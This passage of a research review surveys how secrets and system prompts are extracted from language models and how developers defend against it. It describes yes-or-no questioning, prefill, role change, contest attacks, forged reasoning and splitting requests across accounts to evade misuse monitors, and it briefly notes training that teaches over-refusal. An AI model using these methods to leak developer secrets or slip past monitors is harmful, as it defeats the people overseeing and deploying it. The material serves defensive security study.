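One control in the 2025 study suggests that the earlier exchange has to resemble the later request, although the researchers did not set out to test this. GPT-4o mini first agreed to help with an unspecified task and then received the request for an insult. It complied 13% of the time, less often than when asked directly, so agreeing to help in general did not have the effect that agreeing to a similar request did.

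### Secrets that researchers trained into models

These experiments measured harmful or objectionable answers. Other researchers have tested extraction on models that they had trained to keep a secret.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a word-guessing game. Each version had its own secret word and had to give hints without saying the word or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to learn it from the hints it was trained to give. The researchers then tried to extract each word, with ten attempts per method.

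| Method | Words found within ten attempts | Individual attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefill before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Prefill after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

Prefill, in which the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, rarely worked on its own but usually did after a few turns of play. A likely reason is that a model has to use the secret word internally to give hints about it. Cywiński and colleagues examined models as they gave hints and found that the secret word often had a high probability in the middle and later layers. A game could help an attacker by making the model use a secret that it could otherwise ignore, as the hint may have done in the Windows-key case. But when prefill was used on its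 own, it followed an empty user message, so some of the difference may come from having any conversation at all.

In the most successful method, the model gave hints as intended, without having to break its rules, and another language model guessed the word. If a game requires informative hints, a model can follow the rules perfectly and still give away the secret.

The same researchers and several others tested more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published in October 2025. They trained three sets of models:

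- The first set played the word-guessing game again.
- The second gave advice that fitted a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.
- The third followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal what it said.

The first two sets used Gemma 2 9B and the third used Llama 3.3 70B. This time, the training included examples of attempts to extract the secret. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for. It tried to guess the secret from the target model's replies or, for some methods, from information about the target model's activations.

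Prefill and a change of role each extracted the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. For the change of role, the model wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The idea was that the model had learned secrecy as part of its assistant character and might not apply it when writing as the user.

The result fits that idea but does not prove it, because the researchers combined the change of role with a dictated opening for the user's message, and a dictated opening worked very well without the change of role. Neither method is possible in a normal chat window.

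The success rates need careful interpretation, because an auditor guessing at random would get the gender right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity in meaning.

Several other methods mostly failed. The models resisted long runs of invented conversations in which an assistant gave away secrets, though the researchers could fit only a limited number into the prompt. Adding random noise to the activations or making the output more random helped little. Tools that read the activations helped the auditor with two of the three kinds of secret, but less than prefill did. A model may not need to use the secret internally to refuse a direct question, in which case these tools have little to find.

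Almost every method failed on the word-guessing models, including prefill and writing as the user. The researchers think training had strongly suppressed the secret word itself. These methods worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, so the knowledge was still in the models.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can keep different rules for different characters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews what the main one writes. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the main persona produced harmful content and the honest one approved it. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main persona succeeded. An automated attacker that targeted the honest persona directly needed four attempts on average.

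### What people tried in public contests

Contests show which techniques attackers choose when none is assigned. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected 126,808 attacks from an online game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded players' bank accounts. Attackers won by getting the model to reveal an access code or to grant access without it. The researchers used software to sort 3,912 distinct successful attacks into rough groups, and direct requests made up the largest group with a clear strategy.

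| Strategy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Direct request or order | 374 |
| Required opening | 221 |
| Role-play as a talking door | 109 |
| Creative writing | 52 |
| Other role-play | 22 |

These counts do not show that direct requests worked best, because Toyer and colleagues did not sort the failed attacks the same way. Direct requests may lead the list because players tried them most. Players also copied each other. Most began with simple, direct attacks, and the talking door spread only after someone found that it worked well. Many attacks also combined several strategies.

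According to Damianakis and Psounis, HackAPrompt, another 2023 contest, contributed to a list of 29 techniques that includes bans on refusing. The list shows that people had thought of these techniques, but not how often they worked.

In a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, players tried to extract a secret string from the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 chats succeeded. The models often refused direct requests. The winning teams combined techniques and adapted them to each defence, and some found that opening with harmless questions made the model more cooperative later.

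Longer conversations succeeded more often. About 3% of chats with a single user message succeeded, compared with about 11% of those with four to seven, calculated from the totals that Debenedetti and colleagues give. This doesn't prove that the extra messages caused the success, since attackers may have continued mainly when they were making progress.

Damianakis and Psounis counted techniques across many datasets when they built PIAtlas. The table compares 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an email assistant that had working defences.

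| Technique | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |

Priming was therefore fairly uncommon in both. Output coercion was also almost never used alone. In the benchmarks, only 3 of the 391 templates that constrained the reply used no other technique, and 75 also changed the situation. When a combined attack succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the constraint contributed.

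The benchmark figures also depend heavily on a few sources. In the breakdown by dataset, BrowseSafe, a benchmark for AI web browsers, supplies about 550 of the roughly 630 templates with scenario framing, and another benchmark, PIArena, supplies about 280 of the 391 with output coercion.

Scenario framing fell from 13.6% to 4.3%, perhaps because attackers gave up on it when they faced a real defence. But the contest also had a different goal, making an assistant send an email, and a persona or game may be less useful for that than for extracting a secret. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a separate taxonomy of jailbreaks, lists role-play among the most used approaches. PIAtlas would miss much of this role-play because it leaves out collections made only for jailbreaking.

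Across all techniques, 4.9% of distinct submissions succeeded in the SaTML contest and 1.4% in LLMail-Inject, or 2.2% for the two together. Damianakis and Psounis do not break these rates down by technique. They warn that how often a technique appears in public datasets reflects what the datasets' creators chose to include, not how dangerous it is.

Rare techniques can also go untested. None of the four agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences contains a template with scenario framing, so a defence could get a perfect score on all four without being tested against a persona or a game.

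### Newer models

Newer models seem harder to influence with simple tactics. Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, compared with about 39 points for GPT-4o mini the year before. The requests were different, so not all of the drop is due to better models. The researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, and that they had to make the tactics less obvious to get an effect.

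*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) reports that two older multi-turn attacks had success rates at or near zero against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its own newer method often succeeded.

Expert attackers do not seem to rely mainly on role-play either. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, 19 used ciphers. Role-play was one of several techniques used in the other nine. The researchers chose them all for variety, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what experts prefer.

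More recent models remain vulnerable to attackers who can adapt. In preliminary tests on models including GPT-6 Sol, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model repeatedly revise its prompt injections, guided by PIAtlas. The injections succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks. The researchers have not yet reported how much of that success came from roles or games.

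## How much can yes-or-no answers give away?

With enough truthful yes-or-no answers, an attacker can work out a whole secret without the model writing any part of it. A four-digit code takes at least 14 answers and a random eight-letter password at least 38. The attacker needs more answers if some are wrong, and fewer if the secret is predictable.

### One bit per answer

Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of N strings. A truthful yes-or-no answer rules out the strings that don't fit it, and the most informative question rules out half of them whichever way the answer goes. That is one bit of information. To be sure of ending up with a single string, the attacker needs at least

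log₂ N

answers, rounded up. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, give this as the classical result for the game of twenty questions. Thirteen answers can separate only 2¹³ = 8,192 cases, too few for the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, while fourteen can separate 16,384.

| Secret | Possibilities | Bits | Truthful answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is the case | 2 | 1 | 1 |
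| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 | 14 |
| Six random letters (either case) or digits | 57 billion | 35.7 | 36 |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 37.6 | 38 |

Other forced formats can reveal more per answer. An answer that can take k forms carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 2 bits for a letter from A to D and 4.7 bits for any letter of the alphabet. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can carry up to 16.6 bits, more than a four-digit code. A one-word reply can therefore reveal much more than a reply of true or false.

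The limit of one bit is an average over the possible answers. If someone asks whether the code is 4831, a truthful "yes" reveals all 13.3 bits but has only a one in 10,000 chance of being the answer. A "no" rules out only that code. On average, the question yields about 0.0015 bits, and trying codes one at a time takes about 5,000 guesses.

Yes-or-no answers can confirm a guess more easily than they can reveal something unknown. If an attacker already suspects that a shop's chatbot has instructions to recommend the shop's own brand, one truthful answer settles the question, so the attacker loses nothing by using a true-or-false format. An attacker with no idea of a password has to work it out from answers about its parts or properties, and the model has to get those answers right.

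Most real secrets fall somewhere in between, because people don't choose them at random. If string x has probability μ(x), the uncertainty about the secret is its entropy:

H(μ) = Σ μ(x) log₂ (1 / μ(x))

Dagan and colleagues explain that the best strategy needs between H(μ) and H(μ) + 1 truthful answers on average. If a four-digit code has an even chance of being one of 100 favourites, such as memorable years, its entropy H(μ) is 11.0 bits instead of 13.3. The drop is larger for a password that is an ordinary word. If a developer picks an eight-letter word from a list of 10,000 and the attacker knows the list, 14 answers are enough instead of 38.

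### When some answers are wrong

Models make mistakes, and one wrong answer can give the attacker the wrong string. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 38 in a row are all correct is 0.9³⁸, or about 2%. The attacker needs extra answers to detect and correct the errors.

Information theory also gives the minimum for this case. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

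H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty added by the chance p that an answer is wrong. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of information per answer. Dividing the size of the secret in bits by this figure gives the rough minimum number of questions needed to extract it reliably. Dagan and colleagues credit this result to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Answers for a four-digit code | Answers for eight random letters |
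|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 14 | 38 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 15 | 41 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 26 | 71 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 71 | 200 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 458 | 1,295 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

An attacker who accepts some risk of getting the wrong string might manage with fewer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum that includes this risk, ε:

number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

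Here K is the number of possible strings and I is the information in each reply. With a 10% risk and 0.53 bits per answer, an attacker needs at least 62 answers to recover the eight letters. The formula doesn't guarantee that any attacker can do that well.

A model that is wrong 90% of the time leaks as much as one that is wrong 10% of the time, provided the attacker knows it is usually wrong and reverses every answer. Random answers leak nothing, and the same is true of a constant "no". The smaller GPT-OSS model's behavior in the Hangman experiment was close to a constant "no".

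Real models may leak less than the table suggests. A model receives text as tokens, so an eight-letter password may reach it as two or three chunks. To answer a question about the fifth letter, it has to work out how those chunks are spelled. A model that reasons privately can spell out the password before answering, which probably removes much of this difficulty.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misjudges a letter once may misjudge it every time. Designers of statistical databases have studied the same issue. *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, a review article on privacy, considers a database that adds fresh random noise to every reply. An analyst can find the true value by repeating the question and averaging the replies. If the noise is the same each time, repeating the question doesn't help, although asking it in different words may.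 An attacker is in a similar position when a chatbot's errors are stable.

Some defenders deliberately make a model give consistent wrong answers. Debenedetti and colleagues report that all three winning defences in the 2024 SaTML contest put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys. A model that answers questions about a decoy can be consistent and still reveal nothing about the real secret, just like a model that invents its answers. But some attackers recognised the decoys and got past them.

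### What filters miss and refusals reveal

Many applications search each reply for the secret before the user sees it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. When attackers plainly asked the model to repeat the prompt, the filter cut their success rate to 0% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one version of Vicuna.

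The filter was less effective when the researchers told the model to write the prompt in an altered form. Alpaca 7B, the weakest of the three models, could hardly follow that instruction and revealed at most 0.2% of the prompts. Vicuna 33B revealed 24% to 46%, depending on the set of prompts, and Llama 2 70B revealed 68% to 80%. These models are long out of date, but the pattern is a bad sign for text matching because current models follow such instructions far better.

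A reply of "true" contains no part of the secret in any form, so a filter that searches replies for the secret has nothing to match. A reviewer who reads each conversation separately can also miss a leak. In the SaTML contest, attackers occasionally extracted a secret one character per chat, and the contest's records labelled only the last chat as a success.

A filter can help an attacker confirm a guess. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a system blocks any output matching its training data, an attacker can learn from the blocking what the data contains.

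Refusals can also leak information. If a model can say yes, say no or refuse, each reply can carry up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits on average. A single refusal can reveal more than that. Suppose a chatbot says no to most wrong guesses at a four-digit code but refuses to comment when the first two digits are right. One refusal then narrows 10,000 codes to 100, which is 6.6 bits. A chatbot that refuses every question about the code reveals nothing by refusing.

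*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) counts refusals and partial answers in its estimate of leakage. If each exchange leaks at most ℓ bits on average, a secret of H bits takes at least H/ℓ exchanges to extract. The paper's illustrative example assumes about 0.05 bits per exchange. At that rate, the eight letters would take at least 752 exchanges. A model that leaks only through its refusals can therefore still be fairly safe if the secret is long and random.

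### The same problem in databases

Blind SQL injection is a close parallel from web security. The attacker enters a database command into a web form but cannot see what the database returns, only whether the page behaves normally. Each request reveals one bit, and enough requests can recover stored text. A database responds exactly and consistently, so the attacker has fewer errors to correct than with a language model. But programmers can fix this vulnerability, which David C doubts is possible for prompt injection.

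Statistical databases are a better parallel for cases where every question is legitimate. A hospital might let researchers count patients but forbid questions about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) shows how two permitted questions get around this rule. The first is how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and the second is how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

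In statistics, a tracker is a sequence of questions that isolates a person or small group. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), it is feasible to build one for any subgroup without many resources. A database can refuse a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would single out too few people. But it then has to keep a record of all earlier questions, and several users can still collude by dividing the questions among themselves.

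Refusals can also reveal information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that checks all previous answers before either giving the next one or replying "Denied". Suppose a user learns that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cara is £90,000, and then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's. If the true answer is below £90,000, giving it would reveal that Cara earns £90,000, so the auditor replies "Denied". If the true answer is £90,000, the auditor can give it. A user who understands the rule can therefore infer Cara's salary from the denial.

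The remedy is to decide whether to refuse using only what the user already knows. The user could then predict the refusal, so it adds no information. In the example, the auditor would deny the second question whatever the salaries were. For a chatbot, this means refusing based on a question's subject and never on how close the guess is.

Small errors in the answers also give little protection. Suppose a database holds one sensitive yes-or-no fact about each of 10,000 people and will report how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* proves that if every count is wrong by at most E, an attacker who asks about all possible groups can reconstruct all but 4E of the facts. With errors of up to 24, that is at least 99% of the database. Asking about every group is impossible in practice, but the article also cites a result that far fewer random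 questions are enough when the errors are small. Dwork and Roth state the general rule that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker can also piece together dangerous knowledge from permitted answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from an ordinary jailbreak, which succeeds when the model produces a forbidden reply. Here the attacker infers the forbidden answer from replies that are each acceptable, so an evaluator who checks replies one at a time finds nothing wrong.

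They measure the leak by how much the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises:

leakage = p_after × log( p_after / p_before )

The first factor reduces the score when the attacker is still unsure at the end. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. Multiplying by the first factor gives leaks of about 2.9 bits and 0.03 bits, respectively.

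The researchers tested this with biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model sent a larger model, protected by the filter, either related questions that looked harmless or jailbreak prompts meant to make it answer the original question. The table shows the average leakage.

| Attacking model and subject | Related questions | Jailbreak |
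|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Related questions leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. They also triggered the filter less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, compared with up to 2.07 times for the jailbreak. The experiment used 2024 models and did not limit their replies to yes or no. It therefore supports the general idea that permitted replies can together reveal restricted content, but it does not estimate how much forced formats leak.

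Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence that limits the expected leakage of each reply to ε. If the replies don't depend on one another in ways that reveal more, k replies leak at most kε in total. The system enforces the limit by returning the model's reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one reply)

or 1 if the result is greater than 1. As an invented example, suppose that one reply can leak up to 1 bit and that the defender will tolerate 5 bits over 50 questions. Then ε is 0.1 and t is 0.1, so nine replies in ten come back empty. Honest users get the same empty replies, and the system keeps only a tenth of its usefulness on the questions it protects. The researchers prove a more general limit too: any defence of this type restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the attacker's.

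How much usefulness the model loses in that trade-off depends on what it is protecting. A shop's customers don't need to know about a secret discount code, so the model can refuse every question about it and remain almost as useful. Questions about how a disease spreads may come from nurses and students as well as attackers, so refusing them all would make the model much less useful.

Later research has mostly looked for patterns across many requests instead of limiting each reply. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a monitor cannot detect this kind of misuse from single prompts. It cites people who got remote jobs under false identities by asking a model for cover letters and interview answers, each of which looked innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalises the problem as detecting messages that are harmful only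 in combination. It requires a monitor to flag the misuse within a set window, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging everything early.

Keeping a history works only if the monitor can link related requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested monitors against attackers who spread their requests over accounts that nobody could connect. It used 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests that called for the same abilities. Monitors were allowed to deny at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitoring policies either failed to stop the attacks or denied too many legitimate requests. On types of task that were new to the defence, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

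The paper concludes that defenders need something more, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. This also applies to true-or-false questioning, where a limit of ten questions per chat won't protect a secret that takes 14 questions to extract if the attacker can open a second chat.

### How much of a system prompt can attackers recover?

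In 2023, plain requests were usually enough to extract all or nearly all of a system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 105 requests per system prompt on 11 models, using system prompts from three collections. They counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The average success rate ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca 7B to 95.2% for Llama 2 70B, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. More capable models tended to leak more, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

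The researchers also had to tell real prompts from invented ones. They trained a small model to check whether each extracted text was consistent with the texts extracted by other requests. When this model was at least 90% confident in an extraction, it was usually right. An attacker can therefore often confirm an extracted prompt without a copy of the original, although decoys could mislead this kind of check.

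Kaneko and Baldwin measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the attacker can see. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, with attacks meant to reveal system prompts, get past safety training and recover text the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who saw only the reply needed about a thousand queries. Also seeing the probabilities of the reply's tokens cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

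When attackers adapted each query to earlier replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Extra information helped much less when attacks didn't adapt. This is a good reason to hide token probabilities and private reasoning from users, since both can reveal far more than a one-word answer. The experiments measured, in bits, how much a reply reveals about whether the attack has succeeded, so these figures don't translate directly into letters of a password.

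Newer studies disagree about how well a system prompt can be kept secret. *Just Ask* (2026) extracted system prompts from frontier models and concludes that current technology cannot keep them secret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that an explicit instruction not to disclose the prompt weakened every attack it tested, and protected the core of the prompt especially well. But its attacks were not designed to get past defences. The instruction may stop casual attempts but fail against an attacker who adapts, as all 44 defences in the SaTML contest did at least once.

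These results provide little evidence about true-or-false questioning. Zhang and colleagues, and Kaneko and Baldwin, counted a system-prompt extraction as successful only if the recovered text closely matched most of the prompt. If a chatbot with a long prompt revealed only its discount code, one yes-or-no answer at a time, the attack would count as a failure under both methods.

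## How are models trained to resist priming?

Model makers mostly train against priming indirectly. They teach a model to rank its developer's rules above a user's orders, to return to refusing after it has begun to comply, to think about its rules before it answers, and to consider what a reply would reveal. OpenAI's latest models resist nearly every single-message attempt to override a developer's instructions. It is much less clear whether they can keep a secret through many one-word answers, because there are no separate published scores for that case.

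### Ranking instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training addresses both fixed answer formats and role-play. An order to answer in one word or play a character is an instruction from the user, so it should not override a developer's rule. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2024. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the original hierarchy ranked the provider's system message first, then the user, then tool outputs. OpenAI has since put the developer between the provider and the user.

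Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, write the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the possible replies. Let B₀ be every reply the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower instruction counts only when the model can follow it without breaking a higher one.

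Suppose the developer of the shop's chatbot has told it to reveal nothing about the discount code and never to lie. A user then asks whether the code begins with S and orders it to reply only with true or false. The honest answer would reveal something about the code and the other would be a lie, so no reply can follow every instruction. The model should ignore the format order and decline in its own words. But if the developer only told the model never to write out the code, an honest "true" or "false" follows every instruction. Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly will then give the code away over a series of such questions.

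A persona set by a user ranks equally low. Damianakis and Psounis point out that OpenAI's Model Spec does not let role-play override higher-level instructions. But a persona in the system prompt carries the developer's authority, so only the model maker's own rules outrank it. Lu and colleagues put their personas, which were very effective, in the system prompt.

To train models to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues built deliberately easy tasks, so that a failure would come from choosing the wrong instruction rather than from the difficulty of the task. Each task has a trusted instruction, a slot for an attack, and a short program that grades the reply. Several tasks involve a secret, such as a PIN, a password or the system prompt, including two called "partial-password" and "partial-pin". In others, the trusted instruction requires a fixed format, such as valid JSON, and the attacker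 tries to make the model break it. This is the reverse of priming, in which the attacker supplies the format.

A second language model, without safety training, writes an attack, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the grade, until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final attack several times and learns from the grades. The attacker is told to use a variety of strategies, so it could well produce forced formats and personas, but the results are not broken down by strategy.

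Guo and colleagues fix the grading rule before anyone writes the attack, using only the trusted instruction, so that an attacker can't confuse the grader. This kind of grading may miss leaks in one-word answers. A program that checks the reply for a PIN will pass "true" whatever the question was, so it would have to check the question as well to detect the leak.

When the researchers trained GPT-5 Mini this way, the average share of replies that respected the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 sets of tests. The table shows some of the individual results. In its first three rows, the trusted instruction is in the system message. Gandalf is a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot.

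| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password (Gandalf attacks) | 99% | 99% |
| Guarding an account (Tensor Trust attacks) | 86% | 94% |
| Tutor withholding the answer to a maths problem | 96% | 99% |
| Completing harmless versions of the training tasks | 79% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The last row shows a drawback, and a separate measure of how well users like the model's style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. In the tutor test, the model may give hints as long as it withholds the final answer, so the test would not count a piece-by-piece leak.

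The same training can help stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge if the system prompt contains the safety rules, because a harmful request then conflicts with a higher instruction. With such rules in place, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model handled 86% of conflicts between the system message and the developer's message correctly both before and after training.

Training only makes a model more likely to respect the ranking of system rules above user requests. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request and follow it instead of the system's rule.

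### Training against an attacker that also learns

The attacking model used to train GPT-5 Mini could revise its messages but never learned from one task to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker, also called GPT‑Red, that does learn. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT‑Red for making a defender fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

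In a recreation of an earlier contest on indirect injection, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

OpenAI measured that figure in settings held out from training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same attacker, GPT‑Red. GPT‑Red had finished its own training by then, so it never had the chance to learn what works on GPT-5.6. The figure is also an average, and some attacks may succeed more often than it suggests. An early version of GPT‑Red discovered that it could forge a piece of the model's private reasoning, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that this attack succeeds less than 10% of the time.

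A model that has become much better at protecting a developer's secrets from prompt injections has not necessarily become better at withholding dangerous knowledge during jailbreaks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol performs about as well as its predecessors against multi-turn jailbreaks, though OpenAI was still changing that test and calls the results directional.

### Turning back after a bad start

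Prompts that dictate how a reply must open work because, in many models, safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 2 by training it on replies that begin as a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary helpful examples to keep the model useful. When the researchers then started a harmful answer for the model, it continued it only a few percent of the time, down from more than half before the training.

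Training a model to recover partway through a reply works well against required openings and prefill, at least in an old model. It does little when the reply is a single letter, because the first token already contains the whole answer.

The remedy would have to act before the reply starts, as the written assessment in ShallowDefend does. That assessment could therefore, in principle, protect a one-word answer as well as a long one.

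### Thinking about the rules first

OpenAI also uses a model's private reasoning for safety, through a method called deliberative alignment. The method teaches the model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps its models follow specific policies and resist attempts to bypass them.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, applied the idea to the instruction hierarchy. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of their user prompts so that part of each conflicted with the system prompt. Training rewarded the model for working out how the user and system prompts related, rejecting the conflicting part and still helping with the rest. For example, a user who asks for a table of products, prices and discount codes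 should get the table without the codes if sharing them conflicts with the system prompt.

Guo and colleagues criticise this training set because many of its tasks are hard in themselves, its attacks are fixed, and it is more likely to teach a model to refuse too much. They are comparing it with their own set, but their point about fixed attacks is fair, because a model that has seen only one version of each attack may learn to recognise only that wording.

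Of these methods, reasoning seems the most likely to work when the user forces an answer format, because an order to reply in one word limits the reply but not the reasoning. While reasoning, the model can detect that a true-or-false question is about the secret and decide to break the format. If it can see the earlier questions, it can also detect that the user has been asking about one letter after another.

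An attacker can get around this by dictating the reasoning or banning it. Constrained decoding can also force a model to output "true" or "false" even when its reasoning ends in a decision to decline. The format order might also affect the reasoning itself, but Epifantsev and colleagues did not test this.

### Judging what the reply gives away

OpenAI has also moved away from training models to make a yes-or-no decision about refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the alternative, which is to train models based on the content of their output. A model does well if its answer is safe and as helpful as safety allows.

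In role-play, a model that can only comply or refuse has to drop the character to stay safe, whereas a model trained to give safe completions can continue the story and leave out the restricted content. Models did something similar when Lu and colleagues pushed them back towards their assistant character.

OpenAI tests the result on difficult conversations modelled on real use, with its other safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add too many warnings to its answers. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

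A one-word format rules out the partly helpful answers that safe completions depend on. If the answer is "B", the model has to disclose it, lie or break the format, which is close to the old choice between complying and refusing. These replies are also awkward to grade, since "B" looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Training that followed Chen and colleagues in not counting a bare letter as harmful would not discourage a model from giving it.

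### What the current system cards measure

Some of OpenAI's earlier system cards gave separate scores for protecting a password or a phrase. The GPT-6 Astra card gives one score for all direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy. The model resisted 99.99% of them, and OpenAI describes the test as saturated. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol also scored 99.99% on direct attacks. On indirect attacks, which arrive through outside text, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and Astra 99.79%.

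In the direct test described in the GPT-5.6 card, GPT‑Red plays a user who wants to get past a constraint in a higher-priority message. The tasks are updated versions of OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy tasks, with better grading. The attacker controls only one message in the final attack, and the score is an average over all attempts.

An attacker with only one message can't extract even a four-digit code through yes-or-no answers. The test could still reveal a weakness to priming if it counted a single truthful "true" as a failure, but the card does not specify whether it does.

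An average over attempts also looks better than the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.01%, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 100 attempts and 9.5% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some secrets are better protected than others, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

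The security company Gray Swan tested models against repeated attempts, using 1,810 indirect attacks from its public contests. In these attacks, injected text is meant to make an agent steal data or do other damage. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test used different attacks, so the 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 99.79%, but it is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

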